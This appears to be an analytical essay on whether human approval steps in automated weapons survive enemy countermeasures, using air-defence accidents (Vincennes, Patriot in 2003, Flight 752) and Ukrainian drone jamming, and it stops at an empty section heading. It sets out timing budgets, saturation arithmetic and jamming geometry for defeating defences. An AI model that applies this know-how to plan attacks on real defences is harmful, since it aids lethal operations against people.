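# Whether a human checkpoint in AI-enabled weapons survives enemy countermeasures at machine speed

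## What a human checkpoint is and how an enemy can defeat it

Armed forces increasingly rely on software to find and choose targets and to steer weapons towards them. Many say that a person will approve every use of force, or at least be able to stop it. The human checkpoint is the step at which that person can intervene. It may be a button on a console, a radio call to a commander or a switch that takes a gun off automatic. A checkpoint that works in peacetime trials can still fail in war, because an enemy gains if the decision-maker is slow, confused or absent, and will try to make that happen.

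The kill chain is soldiers' term for the steps from first detection to attack. *The New Revolution in Military Affairs* summarizes it as detecting, targeting and striking a threat. In more detail, a sensor picks something up, a person or a program identifies it, a person or a program decides to attack, and a weapon fires. Military writers often combine this with the "OODA loop" of John Boyd, an American fighter pilot. Boyd split combat into observing, orienting, deciding and acting, and argued that a pilot should aim to complete the loop before the opponent does.

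A person can have one of three levels of control over the chain. If the person is in the loop, the machine cannot attack until they approve. If the person is on the loop, the machine attacks unless they stop it. If the person is out of the loop, nobody can intervene in time.

Steel (2021), in *Hyperwar*, gives three military examples: Project Maven (Pentagon software that picks out targets in drone video and passes them to people) for "in", the Phalanx ship's gun in its automatic mode for "on", and a drone swarm called LOCUST for "out". The swarm is a poor example, because people may be able to call off a swarm even if they find it hard to steer by hand. Trophy, which protects tanks, is a better one because it defeats incoming rockets in milliseconds, according to *Minutes to Seconds to Machines Running the Whole Show*, a paper from the American advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation.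 The Pentagon's definition of an autonomous weapon, which Devitt (2023) quotes in *Meaningful human command*, covers both "on" and "out". It includes any weapon that can select and engage targets without further intervention once someone has activated it, whether or not an operator can override it.

### The argument from speed

The case that the checkpoint cannot last has four steps:

1. Human judgement about the use of force takes seconds, and often much longer.
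2. An enemy, or an enemy's machine, may act or counter faster than that.
3. In such a contest the slower side loses.
4. So a force that keeps a checkpoint will either remove it or see the enemy defeat it.

People made this case well before the current wave of AI. Adams (2001) made it in *Future Warfare and the Decline of Human Decisionmaking*, an article in the US Army War College's quarterly. John Allen, a retired Marine general, and Amir Husain, who ran an AI company, published the best-known version, "On Hyperwar", in the US Naval Institute's *Proceedings* in 2017. Husain and Allen's *When machines will do the planning, executing, and adapting*, an extract from a book on the same theme, defines hyperwar as conflict in which human decisions are "almost entirely absent" from the OODA loop, so each cycle takes almost no time. In such a conflict, people set broad aims, and machines plan, execute,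 adapt, and make thousands of individual decisions with no further input.

Husain hedged more when a reporter questioned him for C4ISRNET's *Emerging hyperwar signals AI fueled machine waged future of conflict* (2017). He said that with too much human control "we'll suffer at the hands of tight enemy OODA loops", but that giving up too much control too soon would harm safety and transparency. Although he was one of the inventors of the thesis, he did not think it covered every kind of war. He expected that pulling the trigger might still require a human in the loop for the foreseeable future, at least in low-intensity conflict and peacetime.

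An opinion essay published by The Cipher Brief in May 2026 explains the mechanism most concisely. Software can cut the time spent on the "observe" and "orient" steps to almost nothing, but the whole cycle runs at human speed as long as a person handles the "decide" step. An opponent who removes the person from that step runs the cycle orders of magnitude faster. The essay limits this claim to a particular class of decisions in particular environments, and says it is easiest to defend for cyber operations and harder for lethal ones.

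*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) describes a ratchet in which AI quickens the pace of war and the quicker pace makes AI more necessary, until people have to cede decisions because they can no longer assess the battlefield. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019) reports that some Chinese scholars call this end point the "battlefield singularity". If the ratchet works this way, premise 2 becomes truer because both sides believe it. The checkpoint could also be lost without anyone deciding to abolish it. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes human decision-making gradually eroding under pressure to match the enemy's speed.

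Premise 1 is the best supported of the four, though the evidence for its numbers is weaker than it looks. Americans for Responsible Innovation proposes a delay of at least five seconds between a machine's recommendation to kill and the attack, with waivers for commanders and exemptions for systems that shoot down projectiles. The figure relies on studies of drivers taking back control from automated cars. With less than about three seconds, drivers could not form even a minimal picture of the situation. Extra time helped them up to about seven seconds, but little after that. However, drivers watch a road and have to steer or brake, while an operator has to work out whether a symbol on a screen is an airliner. The group's upper bound of ten seconds comes from research on delayed position updates, which concerns stale data and provides very little evidence about how long a person can usefully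 think.

These studies support a minimum time for noticing something, and weighing it takes longer. Devitt argues that training can speed up gut reactions, up to a point, but that reflective reasoning cannot go faster at all. Devitt acknowledges that psychologists dispute such a clear division between the two. *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* cites research in which fighters under time pressure tended not to evaluate all the relevant information, and concludes that a machine could in theory do better in those moments.

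Premise 3 is more doubtful, though it has some support. CNAS's *Future of Warfare* (2015), testimony from a Washington think tank to the US Senate, makes the general point that war punishes small disadvantages, so a slightly longer-range sensor or missile can decide who lives. The premise is also close to official policy in the United States. The Lowy Institute's *Speed over judgement is winning the AI arms race* (September 2026) quotes the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, telling an audience at SpaceX to "accelerate like hell". But Dakota Digital Academy's *Limits to Automated & AI-Controlled Military Systems*, whose writer attended four war games, argues that the value of speed had become an assumption, built even into the games that should have tested it. The article points out that Boyd's loop assumed a trustworthy decider, which was reasonable when the decider was a pilot. Corrupted software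 can turn every copy of a machine at once, whereas a human traitor does only local damage, and a side whose software is corrupted would only make its mistakes sooner by acting faster.

Herr (2015), in *Will Humans Matter in the Wars of 2030?*, cites earlier forecasts, going back to the 1960s, that human performance would count for much less in combat, and judges that reports of man's obsolescence "have been exaggerated". This history is a reason to be cautious about the present forecast, but not to dismiss it, because the machines have changed.

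The bigger flaw in premise 3 is that it compares the two sides' decision speeds, when a defender only needs to decide within the time available. If a missile is two minutes away and everything else takes one minute, a person can take ten seconds to decide without weakening the defence, even though a computer would have needed a hundredth of a second. Premise 2 is only that an enemy "may" be faster, and whether that is a disadvantage depends on the fight.

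### Five ways past the checkpoint

Acting faster than the person can respond is only one of five ways to defeat a checkpoint. An enemy can also cut the link to the person, overload them, deceive them, or kill them.

An enemy can cut the link by jamming the radio signal or destroying the relay that carries the picture to the operator and the order back. Husain and Allen list jamming and lost communications among the persistent weaknesses of remotely piloted aircraft. The weapon's designer must choose what it does when the signal drops. If it stops, the enemy has disabled it, but if it continues without the operator, the only checkpoint left is whatever limits someone set before launch.

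An enemy can outrun the person by leaving too little time between detection and impact for approval to arrive. It can use a faster missile, or a slower one that appears late from behind a hill. It can also use a machine that keeps changing its behaviour before a person can respond to the last change.

An enemy can overload the operator by sending many craft at once. The U.S. Naval Institute's *Automation will change sea power* describes swarms of small boats, drones or other craft meant to overwhelm a ship's defences. An operator who might have ample time to deal with any one of them does not have enough for thirty together.

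An enemy can deceive the operator into approving an action based on false information, even if the operator is still in place, connected and has time to decide. The enemy may use decoys, forge signals or tamper with the display. The Dakota Digital Academy article warns of a cyberattack that corrupts the electronic decision aids of a whole platoon. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, makes deception easier. Deception can also lead the operator to withhold approval when an attack is real.

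And an enemy can kill the operators, or shell the post they work from.

Of these attacks, only outrunning the person strictly needs machine speed, because it depends on acting faster than a human can judge. The rest work at any pace. A jammer may take an hour to set up, decoys can stand in a field for a week, and a swarm can fly as slowly as a car as long as enough of it arrives together. Husain mentioned militias that disabled an air-defence missile system for a while by steering commercial drones into its radars by remote control. The drones were cheap and far slower than the system's missiles.

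Removing the person from the loop counters jamming and outrunning and helps a good deal against overload, but it does nothing against deception. An enemy can also fool an automatic weapon's sensors, and no person is there to notice that the data look odd.

### When there is enough time for a person

A checkpoint survives, as far as time goes, if this holds:

> sensing time + link time + (number of decisions × time per decision ÷ number of operators) + time to act ≤ time budget

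The time budget runs from when the threat could first be detected to the last moment a response would still work. Sensing time is how long the radar or camera and its software take to produce something worth deciding on. Link time is how long signals take to travel to the operator and back. Time to act runs from the order to the effect, including the flight of an interceptor. The part in brackets is the human share of the budget. It assumes the worst case, in which all the threats arrive together and each needs its own decision. This is a fair assumption because the enemy chooses when to attack.

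The table shows how an invented air-defence post fares under different kinds of attack. The post has 60 seconds to respond to drones. Sensing takes 10 seconds, the link 2, and the interceptor 18, which leaves 30 seconds for people. Two operators share the work, and each decision takes 10 seconds.

| Situation | Time for decisions | Total | Budget | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four drones | 20 s | 50 s | 60 s | In time |
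| Eight drones (overload) | 40 s | 70 s | 60 s | Too late |
| Four drones, one operator dead | 40 s | 70 s | 60 s | Too late |
| Four fast missiles (outrunning) | 20 s | 50 s | 35 s | Too late |
| Four drones, link jammed | 20 s | No order arrives | 60 s | Fails |
| Four tracks, one a friendly aircraft that the enemy has made look hostile | 20 s | 50 s | 60 s | In time, and wrong |

Killing one of the two operators has the same effect as doubling the number of drones. The post can handle at most six drones, so an enemy who knows its staffing knows how many to send. Adding operators raises that limit and can prevent overload, but it does not stop fast missiles from outrunning the checkpoint. With eight operators and four missiles, the formula gives 5 seconds for decisions and a total of 35 seconds, which exactly fits the budget. But two people cannot split one decision, so four operators would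 sit idle while the other four each took the full 10 seconds, bringing the total to 40. The number of decisions per operator must therefore be rounded up to the next whole number, so it is never less than one.

The condition is necessary for a working checkpoint but not sufficient, because the sum leaves out deception and treats the time per decision as fixed. Deception does not change the sum, as the last row shows, unless decoys add to the number of decisions, in which case they also count as overload. The time per decision is the one quantity that a hurried operator can cut on the spot. If the two operators facing eight drones spend 2 seconds on each instead of 10, the total drops from 70 seconds to 38 and the post is comfortably in time, but each decision then takes less than the 3 seconds that people seem to need to register a situation.

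### Three questions in one phrase

"Human control" covers three separate conditions: that a person approves each attack, that this approval is informed, and that a person limited the machine's actions beforehand by fixing what it may attack, where and for how long. Meeting one condition is no evidence that the others are met. All three are relevant to every case that follows, from ship defences to the talks at the United Nations.

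The harried operators described above approve every attack without being informed about any of them. According to the Cipher Brief essay, a person reviewing machine-made targets at speed can really only do a sanity check, judging whether each target looks like the kind one would expect. The essay considers this check valuable because a person can spot some machine errors at once. But the reviewer cannot go through the intelligence behind the list, and so cannot tell whether the reasoning was right. The essay's wartime example comes from press reports by +972 Magazine and Local Call about Lavender, software that produced target lists for Israel's campaign in Gaza. According to those reports, operators under heavy pressure to strike quickly approved lists they could not check at that pace.

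A second example involves no AI. ProPublica reported in 2025 that Microsoft had used engineers in China to maintain American government systems, and had hired "digital escorts" in the United States to enter the changes for them. The escorts knew less than the engineers and often did not understand the work they approved. Lack of expertise, like time pressure, can evidently make an approval meaningless. The essay describes such a checkpoint as the worst of both worlds, because it adds delay without adding safety.

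The third question raises an option that the four-step argument omits. Premise 4 allows only for the checkpoint to be removed or defeated, but a person might also decide earlier. Devitt proposes an "advance control directive", modelled on the advance care directive, in which patients set down, while they are well, what doctors should do once the patients can no longer choose. Commanders would first work with a weapon at length in training, trials and simulation. For a fast system, the simulation would run in slow motion so that people could go through the machine's decisions one at a time. Commanders would then authorise a set of actions within stated limits, without time pressure. Husain and Allen's hyperwar also leaves room for something like this, in the "broad, high-level inputs" that people would still provide, though they say little about how a commander would test those inputs.

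Advance authorisation removes the human share from the time budget in the survival condition. An enemy can no longer block the decision by jamming the link, outrunning the operator, sending too many drones or shelling the command post, because someone has already made it. But the force gives up the chance to change its mind. If a truce begins or a column of refugees enters the area, the jammed link now prevents a recall. Deception also keeps its full effect, but its target shifts from the operator to the rules, since an enemy who learns what the machine may attack can disguise tanks as something else, or something else as tanks. The medical comparison is weakest here, because an illness does not look for gaps in the patient's instructions. Devitt leaves open whether autonomous systems can behave predictably enough for such a contract, and the chapter does not specify the limits any particular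 weapon would need.

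## Missile defence at sea and on land: Phalanx, Aegis and Patriot

Navies used advance authorisation decades before Devitt proposed a directive for it. A sea-skimming missile appears so late that the ship may have to let a machine fire, so someone must decide beforehand what the machine may fire at. Two American ship defences, Phalanx and Aegis, handle this differently.

Phalanx is a radar-guided Gatling gun, in service since 1980, and is a ship's last defence against missiles. It fires about 75 rounds a second and can hit a missile out to roughly 1.5 km. The crew chooses the mode beforehand and can adjust the range of speeds that counts as threatening. In manual mode, the gun tracks a target and waits for an operator to fire. In automatic mode, its radar finds an object and its software checks whether the object is approaching, could hit the ship and is moving at a speed within the set range.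 If so, the gun fires, corrects its aim by tracking its own bullets, and then searches for the next target. It has no friend-or-foe identification system. An operator can order it to hold fire, but a missile flying at 300 metres per second crosses the last 1.5 km in five seconds, and one at 900 in less than two, so the decision that matters is whether to switch the gun to automatic.

Aegis covers far more of the sky. It connects a ship's main radar, computers and long-range missiles, and can track more than a hundred objects at once. *Trust in the Machine* (Montgomery, 2019), a student paper by a US Navy commander, describes how crews program it. Before a deployment, they collect the characteristics of the threats they expect in the area and write "doctrine statements", which are if-then rules. A rule can refer to an object's position, altitude, course and speed, whether it is an aircraft,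 a ship or a submarine, and how it answers an electronic identification signal. An invented example is "if an object is airborne, approaching below 50 metres at more than 250 metres per second, and gives no friendly reply, treat it as hostile and engage". The crew should rewrite the rules when the ship moves to another region.

Aegis can classify each radar contact, work out how to hit the hostile ones, pick a weapon and launch it, all on its own. According to Montgomery, the Navy deliberately does not allow this. The crew writes a pause for human approval into the system's rules, and a switch with a physical key, the Fire Inhibit Switch, disables the missile launchers altogether.

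Operators gave Montgomery two reasons for this. By Navy custom, a human, specifically the ship's captain, should make any decision to kill. The operators also did not trust the system enough, partly because they could not be sure how the doctrine statements would interact, and partly because radar can show objects that are not there, or miss real ones, in rough weather or near a cluttered coast. The second reason matters for advance authorisation in general, because a crew can write every rule itself and still not know how the rules will interact.

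### How long a ship has

A ship's radar cannot detect a low-flying missile until it rises above the horizon. The distance at which this happens depends on the two heights:

> radar horizon in km ≈ 4.12 × (√radar height in metres + √missile height in metres)

The factor of 4.12 allows for the slight bending of radar beams around the Earth. For a radar at 20 metres and a missile at 5 metres, the horizon is about 28 km away. After crossing it, the missile hits in 92 seconds at 300 metres per second, just below the speed of sound, or in 31 seconds at 900.

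Suppose eight such missiles arrive together and one operator needs 10 seconds to approve each interception. The other figures in the table are invented but plausible. The radar takes 4 seconds to establish the tracks, the ship's interceptors average 600 metres per second, and they have to hit the missiles at least 1.5 km away to keep the wreckage off the ship. The operator is on board, so link time is negligible.

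| | 300 m/s | 900 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| From horizon to impact | 92 s | 31 s |
| Time budget (last interception at 1.5 km) | 87 s | 29 s |
| Tracking and interceptor flight | 6.5 s | 6.5 s |
| Left for human decisions | about 80.6 s | about 22.5 s |
| Missiles one operator can approve in time | 8 | 2 |
| Operators needed for all eight | 1 | 4 |

The operator can approve shots at all eight of the slower missiles with half a second to spare. That leaves no time for a second shot if one misses, and a ninth missile would get through. If the missiles are the faster type, six of the eight get through. A lone operator would have to approve each shot in under 3 seconds to stop them all, which is probably too little time even to register the situation.

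The time available for decisions depends on where the radar is. An aircraft at 3,000 metres could detect the same missiles 235 km away, which gives 13 minutes at the lower speed and more than 4 minutes at the higher. That is plenty of time for eight decisions if the aircraft can pass accurate tracks to the ship and the enemy has not jammed the link or shot the aircraft down. Better sensing can therefore preserve a human checkpoint where faster operators could not.

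Drones shift the problem from speed to numbers. One that flies at 50 metres per second takes 100 seconds to cover 5 km, and small drones reflect so little radar energy that a defender may not detect them much further out. Even if nothing else took any time, one operator could approve only ten interceptions. Colonel Marc Pelini, who worked on counter-drone requirements at the Pentagon, expected swarms of hundreds and perhaps thousands. Osborn (2021), in *Should Properly Programmed AI Take Control Of Fast Moving Battlefield Action?*, quotes him as saying that policy required a human somewhere in the decision cycle to authorise the engagement, but also that a defence against swarms would have to give the operator solutions as fast as possible "or operate within a set of parameters". The second option is advance authorisation. (American policy already exempts human-supervised defences against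 saturation attacks from the special review it demands for other autonomous weapons.)

An operator who cannot keep up will find some way to clear the queue. Hill and Gerras, two professors at the US Army War College, describe three. The operator can approve all eight interceptions with one press, approve each recommendation without checking it, or change the settings without permission so that fewer decisions reach them. All three leave a person formally in the loop while the machine in effect makes the choices. Hill and Gerras conclude that weapons which kill without human intervention are probably inevitable, because human approval will either slow the system or exist in name only.

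Their evidence is thin for such a large conclusion. They rely on an analogy with a television comedy about a chocolate factory, general psychology, and the testimony about Lavender, none of which concerns people who defend a ship. Bundling can also be planned. A captain who approves "everything that comes from the north below 50 metres for the next ten minutes" also bundles decisions, but does so openly and within limits that the crew could have tested in advance. Whether this counts as control depends largely on how good the limits are.

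### USS Vincennes: correct data, misread

On 3 July 1988 the Aegis cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people on board. The captain approved the attack. The crew was wrong about the airliner's altitude and identification signal, although the ship's computer had both right.

The crew had some reason to expect an attack. In May 1987 an Iraqi jet had hit another American ship, the frigate USS Stark, with two missiles and killed 37 sailors. The Stark's crew had observed the jet for an hour, and its captain had chosen not to engage. The United States then loosened its rules for opening fire in the region, as Bode and Watts recount in *Meaning-less Human Control* (2021), a study of air defence accidents. On the morning of the shootdown, the Vincennes was fighting Iranian speedboats when the airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport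 that military aircraft also used. The flight appeared on the ship's radar at 10:47, and the captain decided to fire at 10:51. Admiral William Fogarty, the Navy's investigator, found that about 3 minutes 40 seconds passed between the captain first becoming aware of a possible threat and deciding to fire (quoted in Montgomery).

In that time the crew attributed a military identification code to an aircraft that was sending a civilian one, and told the captain that it was descending when it was climbing. They radioed warnings and took the silence as a sign of hostility, although the pilot was probably not listening on those channels. The officer in charge of air defence could have checked the altitude on his display but did not. The captain of a nearby frigate, USS Sides, which had the same radar data but no Aegis, judged from the aircraft's behaviour that it was not a threat.

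Montgomery concludes that the passengers might have lived if the crew had relied on the machine. This is true insofar as the crew should have believed the readings. But if the crew had let Aegis fire by itself, it might still have shot down the airliner, depending on the doctrine statements loaded that day. Aegis also could not tell one type of aircraft from another, so the crew did not overrule an identification of the plane as an airliner.

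Aegis also contributed to the misreading. Bode and Watts report that it automatically changed the airliner's track number and that the old number then went to an American jet landing on a carrier elsewhere in the region. The captain did not know about the change, and anyone who looked up the old number would have found an aircraft that was descending. *Machine Failing* (2024) uses the Vincennes as one of four military cases to argue that accidents arise partly from how armed forces buy and develop software, not only from operators' mistakes. The Navy seems to have accepted some of this, because a seven-year research programme after the shootdown led it to redesign the Aegis displays.

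Fogarty thought that time pressure played a significant role, and the captain's attention was mostly on the speedboats. But 3 minutes 40 seconds is as long as 22 of the ten-second decisions in the table, and somebody could have read the altitude again in a few seconds. The argument from speed therefore explains less of this case than its defenders might like. The speedboats had overloaded the captain without adding any targets to the air-defence queue, which suggests that an enemy can use up the time people have to judge a missile without firing many.

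### Patriot in 2003

Patriot is the US Army's main defence against aircraft and missiles, and it too has two modes. In semi-automatic mode it cannot fire until an operator approves. In automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it, and the crew can also abort the missile in flight. *Patriot Wars* (2017), by John Hawley, an Army psychologist who worked on the system for more than 35 years, traces the logic of the automatic mode to Safeguard, an earlier system built to shoot down Soviet nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Safeguard could be set to fire readily because almost nothing friendly flies that high and failing to stop a missile would have meant a nuclear explosion. Patriot operates at lower altitudes, where airliners and friendly jets also fly.

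The Army originally told Patriot crews not to use the automatic mode. That changed in the 1991 Gulf War, when Iraqi Scud missiles left crews too little time to manage each step of an interception themselves. The Army was impressed, and by the 2003 invasion of Iraq it routinely relied on automation.

Early on 23 March 2003, a British Tornado jet was coming in to land at Ali Al Salem in Kuwait. A Patriot battery tracked it, and the software classified it as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. The symbol on the crew's screen showed one heading straight for them. The crew sent an electronic identification query, got no reply, and fired in self-defence. The pilot and navigator died instantly.

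The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), a summary of the British inquiry, reports that the Patriot crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire and followed the rules of engagement. The errors had accumulated before that decision. The software's definition of an anti-radiation missile covered weapons from all over the world, and the Tornado fit it when starting its descent. A definition based on Iraq's weapons would have been much narrower. The Tornado's identification equipment also had a fault, most likely a failed power supply, that the cockpit did not show. The battery could have checked a second, unencrypted code that all coalition aircraft used in Iraq, but nobody had loaded it.

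The crew also knew too little about the air traffic around them. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they could reach headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. The inquiry thought it likely that more information would have helped them recognise a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder. If they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. The minute they had was useful only to a crew prepared to doubt the symbol, and waiting might have killed them if the missile had been real.

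After this, commanders wanted a second check before anything fired. They left the batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that the system could select a target but not shoot at it until somebody made a launcher ready. On 2 April a false ballistic missile appeared on the screens, which Hawley attributes to electromagnetic interference. The officer directing the batteries from battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He meant only to prepare, but the batteries were still in automatic mode, so the system fired as soon as a launcher was ready. The interceptor's seeker searched for a ballistic missile, found none, and locked on to a nearby US Navy F/A-18, whose pilot died.

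This checkpoint failed because the person who controlled whether Patriot could fire used that control without realising what it would do, a kind of failure that the time budget cannot capture. The Army's board of inquiry recommended a reprimand because he had not aborted the interceptor in flight. Hawley considers this criticism hindsight and doubts that the launch crew ever knew they were shooting at an F/A-18.

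The standby arrangement is also a better example of what Hill and Gerras fear than any they give, and it shows that improvising a human checkpoint can be as dangerous as improvising a shortcut. They expect hurried people to change a system's settings so that the machine can do more. Here commanders changed them so that it would do less, and the unfamiliar combination of modes led to a pilot's death.

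A third incident came between the two, on 25 March, when a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16 and the pilot fired on and destroyed the radar. Nobody was hurt.

The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Pentagon, found that Patriot engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it defended, with eight successes and one probable success. None of the nine caused any damage. But two of the American batteries' eleven engagements hit friendly aircraft.

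The board's own figures show how a fairly accurate system could produce that rate. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. If the software mistook just one sortie in 10,000 for a missile, it would produce about four false alarms alongside nine real missiles, so nearly a third of all alarms would be false. The software had even more chances to make a mistake than the sortie count implies, because several batteries could track the same flight, and the board puts the possible observations of friendly aircraft in the millions. A classifier can be right about almost everything it tracks and still be wrong about many of the objects it identifies as targets. The crew needed to know this, because a hostile symbol deserved much less trust than the system's overall record suggested.

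### Why the crews believed the screen

Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, uses the usual term for what went wrong, automation bias. People monitor the machine less carefully and tend to follow its recommendations. Patriot crews had learned to behave this way. Hawley describes a culture of "reacting quickly, engaging early, and trusting the system without question", and the British inquiry described the crews' training in nearly the same terms.

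Patriot crews had little reason to know better. Operational tests had shown that the software sometimes misclassified aircraft, but the Army neither fully fixed the problem nor covered it in training. Crews practised routines, and inexperienced soldiers often filled key positions. The Army's board of inquiry called Patriot "too lethal" for crews trained to that standard.

Loss of skill made the bias worse. The Army admitted in a briefing, reported in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), that the officers who controlled the batteries had trained mainly against ballistic missiles over 12 years, and that some of the skills they needed to keep track of friendly and enemy aircraft had "atrophied". The human checkpoint depended on those skills. When a machine does the ordinary work, the person practises less, but still has to step in when the situation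 is unusual and the machine is most likely to be wrong.

Even a skilled operator would struggle to stay alert. When Major General Michael Vane asked Army researchers for help after the shootdowns, he described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". In that minute the operator has to notice something odd, rebuild a picture of the airspace and decide whether to overrule the machine. Hawley thinks people are very poor at this, and that an automated system with a badly trained crew is in practice fully automatic.

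Hawley has a stake in this diagnosis, since he had warned the Army about Patriot's automatic mode in 1992 and the shootdowns proved him right. But the diagnosis does not rest on him alone, because the British inquiry and the Defense Science Board had their own evidence and also criticised the training.

### What changed afterwards

The quickest and crudest change came after the F/A-18 was lost, when the US Air Force took away the Patriot batteries' authority to fire, even in self-defence, and required its own controllers to approve each shot. This moved the checkpoint to people with a better view of the airspace, but it added a communication delay that ballistic missile defence often has no time for. Hawley concludes that the decision took Patriot out of the fight. Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles for the batteries to stop, so the effect of the delay is unknown. The restriction, or something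 like it, was still in place when Hawley wrote in 2017.

The Defense Science Board recommended more operator control, better identification equipment, safe corridors for returning aircraft, and better links between air defences. The inquiry into the Tornado led the Royal Air Force to adopt similar recommendations, including an identification check after take-off and a cockpit warning for every kind of transponder failure. Several of these measures would protect aircraft without requiring Patriot operators to think faster, and a working transponder would have saved the Tornado whatever the Patriot crew's state of mind.

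The Army also added oversight to its firing decisions and began to train crews on incidents like those of 2003 and on how to question the system's classifications. According to Hawley, it did not lengthen the training much, and soldiers still moved to other jobs before they became really proficient. Similar mistakes kept occurring in tests of new software, especially when testers departed from the script.

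None of these changes resolves a tension in the board's advice. The board called for more human control partly because the automatic design suited heavy missile attacks, whereas Iraq had launched only a few missiles among thousands of friendly flights. But it also expected future wars to bring missiles and aircraft at the same time. Missiles would then leave too little time for human approval, even though the presence of aircraft would make it dangerous to fire without it. Hawley accepts that a large ballistic missile salvo requires a high level of automation, and warns that operators who supervise too closely can be as harmful as those who trust the system too much. A commander therefore has to know when to change modes, and an enemy has reason to attack during the change or to make it hard to tell which kind of attack is coming.

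### Is a veto of a few seconds control?

Bode and Watts argue that control over air defences has become meaningless in some situations because the machines work too fast and do too much for a supervisor to deliberate. Each new automated function also lowers what armed forces regard as an adequate human role, until a person who can do almost nothing still counts as being in control. They say that to have real control over an attack, an operator must be able to abort it, but must also understand how the system chooses targets and where it tends to fail, know enough about the surrounding situation, and be able to scrutinise the machine's choice rather than over-trust it.

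The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had not been trained to recognise the system's false alarms, their communications equipment was in transit, and they had learned to trust the software. They had a minute to decide, but they might have fired even with ten, so Bode and Watts rightly do not blame speed alone.

In January 2020 an Iranian Tor-M1 air defence unit shot down Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 near Tehran, killing 176 people. Iran was on high alert after attacking American bases in Iraq, and its air defence crews had been warned of incoming cruise missiles. According to an Iranian commander, the operator mistook the airliner for a cruise missile and tried to get approval to fire, but could not reach his superiors because of either jamming or heavy network traffic. He had about ten seconds to decide, and he fired. Iranian officials had first denied that any missile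 hit the plane, so their account calls for some caution. If it is accurate, the operator was required to seek approval and tried to, but the checkpoint still failed because he could not get through. A rule to hold fire when the link failed would have saved the airliner, at the risk of letting a real cruise missile through.

The opposing view, which Bode and Watts set out to refute, is that air defences operate under strict enough limits to count as meaningfully controlled. People decide where the weapon stands, when it is on, which mode it uses and what class of object it may attack. A Phalanx on automatic in the open ocean, with no friendly aircraft nearby, will fire at very little besides missiles. The captain does not need to examine each target, having already decided that anything approaching the ship like a missile should be shot down. It therefore seems unreasonable to say that nobody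 controls the weapon just because two seconds is too short for a supervisor to think.

This reply is sound but limited, and it exposes a weakness in the opposing evidence. Bode and Watts examine accidents, which can show how control fails but not how often. They do not use the successful interceptions of 2003 as test cases, and the Vincennes is an awkward one because its captain had minutes to decide and chose to fire. Their case against the supervisor's veto is still convincing. When a person has a few seconds, no independent information and a habit of accepting what the screen shows, the veto may catch a glaring error but adds little else.

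The reply cannot assume that "narrow target class" describes what the weapon will actually attack. The Army authorised Patriot to shoot at anti-radiation missiles, but the software shot at anything that matched its radar profile of one, including a Tornado returning to base. People had set that limit, but they had not written the profile for Iraq. The soldiers who relied on it did not know how broad it was, and nobody involved in the decision to use it in Kuwait understood what it let through. The class also has to stay narrow after the weapon is switched on. A Phalanx that is safe in an empty ocean becomes dangerous when a friendly helicopter takes off, and the captain has to remember to switch it out of automatic mode.

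The conditions that Bode and Watts demand of the operator are better applied to whoever gives the advance authorisation. That person has more time and can use tests and air traffic maps that a supervisor could not consult during an attack. They can work out which innocent objects would satisfy the rules, and fly some past the radar to check. If this work has been done, human control can survive a salvo that leaves no time for approval, but a supervisor at the console is unlikely to make up for its omission. By this standard, the Aegis operators who told Montgomery that they did not understand how their doctrine statements interacted had a good reason to keep the key turned off, even though the eight fast missiles in the table would probably have sunk them as a result.

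## Drones under jamming in Ukraine

The Tor operator near Tehran could not reach his superiors, but he was sitting at his weapon. The pilot of an attack drone in Ukraine may be 10 km or more from the drone, usually connected to it only by radio. If the enemy cuts that connection, the pilot can no longer correct the attack or call it off, however much time is left.

Most of these weapons are first-person-view drones (FPVs), small quadcopters that carry an explosive charge. The pilot flies one into its target by watching video from its camera. One radio link sends the video to the pilot, and another sends the pilot's commands to the drone. Kateryna Bondar's March 2025 report for CSIS, a Washington think tank, *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, draws on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian officials and with Ukrainian and American manufacturers.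 According to the report, flying an FPV is difficult even without jamming, because the pilot controls pitch, roll, yaw and throttle by hand and the signal can arrive two or three seconds late.

### Why the link fails near the target

A jammer broadcasts noise on the frequencies that a drone or its pilot uses. It works if the noise is strong enough at the receiver to drown out the real signal. Radio power falls with the square of distance, so the signal from a jammer beside the target gets stronger relative to the pilot's as the drone approaches. Suppose the pilot is 10 km from the drone, the jammer is 250 m from it, and both transmit with the same power. The jammer is 40 times closer, so its signal is 1,600 times stronger at the drone. Better antennas and signal processing can make up some of that difference.

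According to CSIS, Russian forces place portable jammers around valuable equipment, each covering a radius of roughly 200 to 300 m, and use much larger ones to disrupt whole areas. Colonel Vadym Sukharevskyi, commander of Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces, said that Ukraine's own jammers also frequently interfere with its drones.

Low flight breaks the link even if nobody jams it. By the horizon formula used for ships, a pilot with an antenna 4 m up has a range of about 49 km over flat ground to a drone flying at 100 m. At 1 m, the range falls to about 12 km, and hills, trees and buildings shorten it much further. The pilot therefore tends to lose the video during the final dive.

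A drone flying at 25 m/s covers its last 500 m in 20 seconds. If the link fails at the start of that stretch and nothing replaces the pilot, the drone flies those 20 seconds without correction. A truck driving at 36 km/h moves 200 m in that time. Even if the truck is parked, a one-degree heading error makes the drone miss by nearly 9 m.

Jamming can stop a pilot's order from reaching the drone, even if the pilot had plenty of time to decide. Engineers can respond by repairing the link or by making the drone less dependent on it.

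### New frequencies and relays

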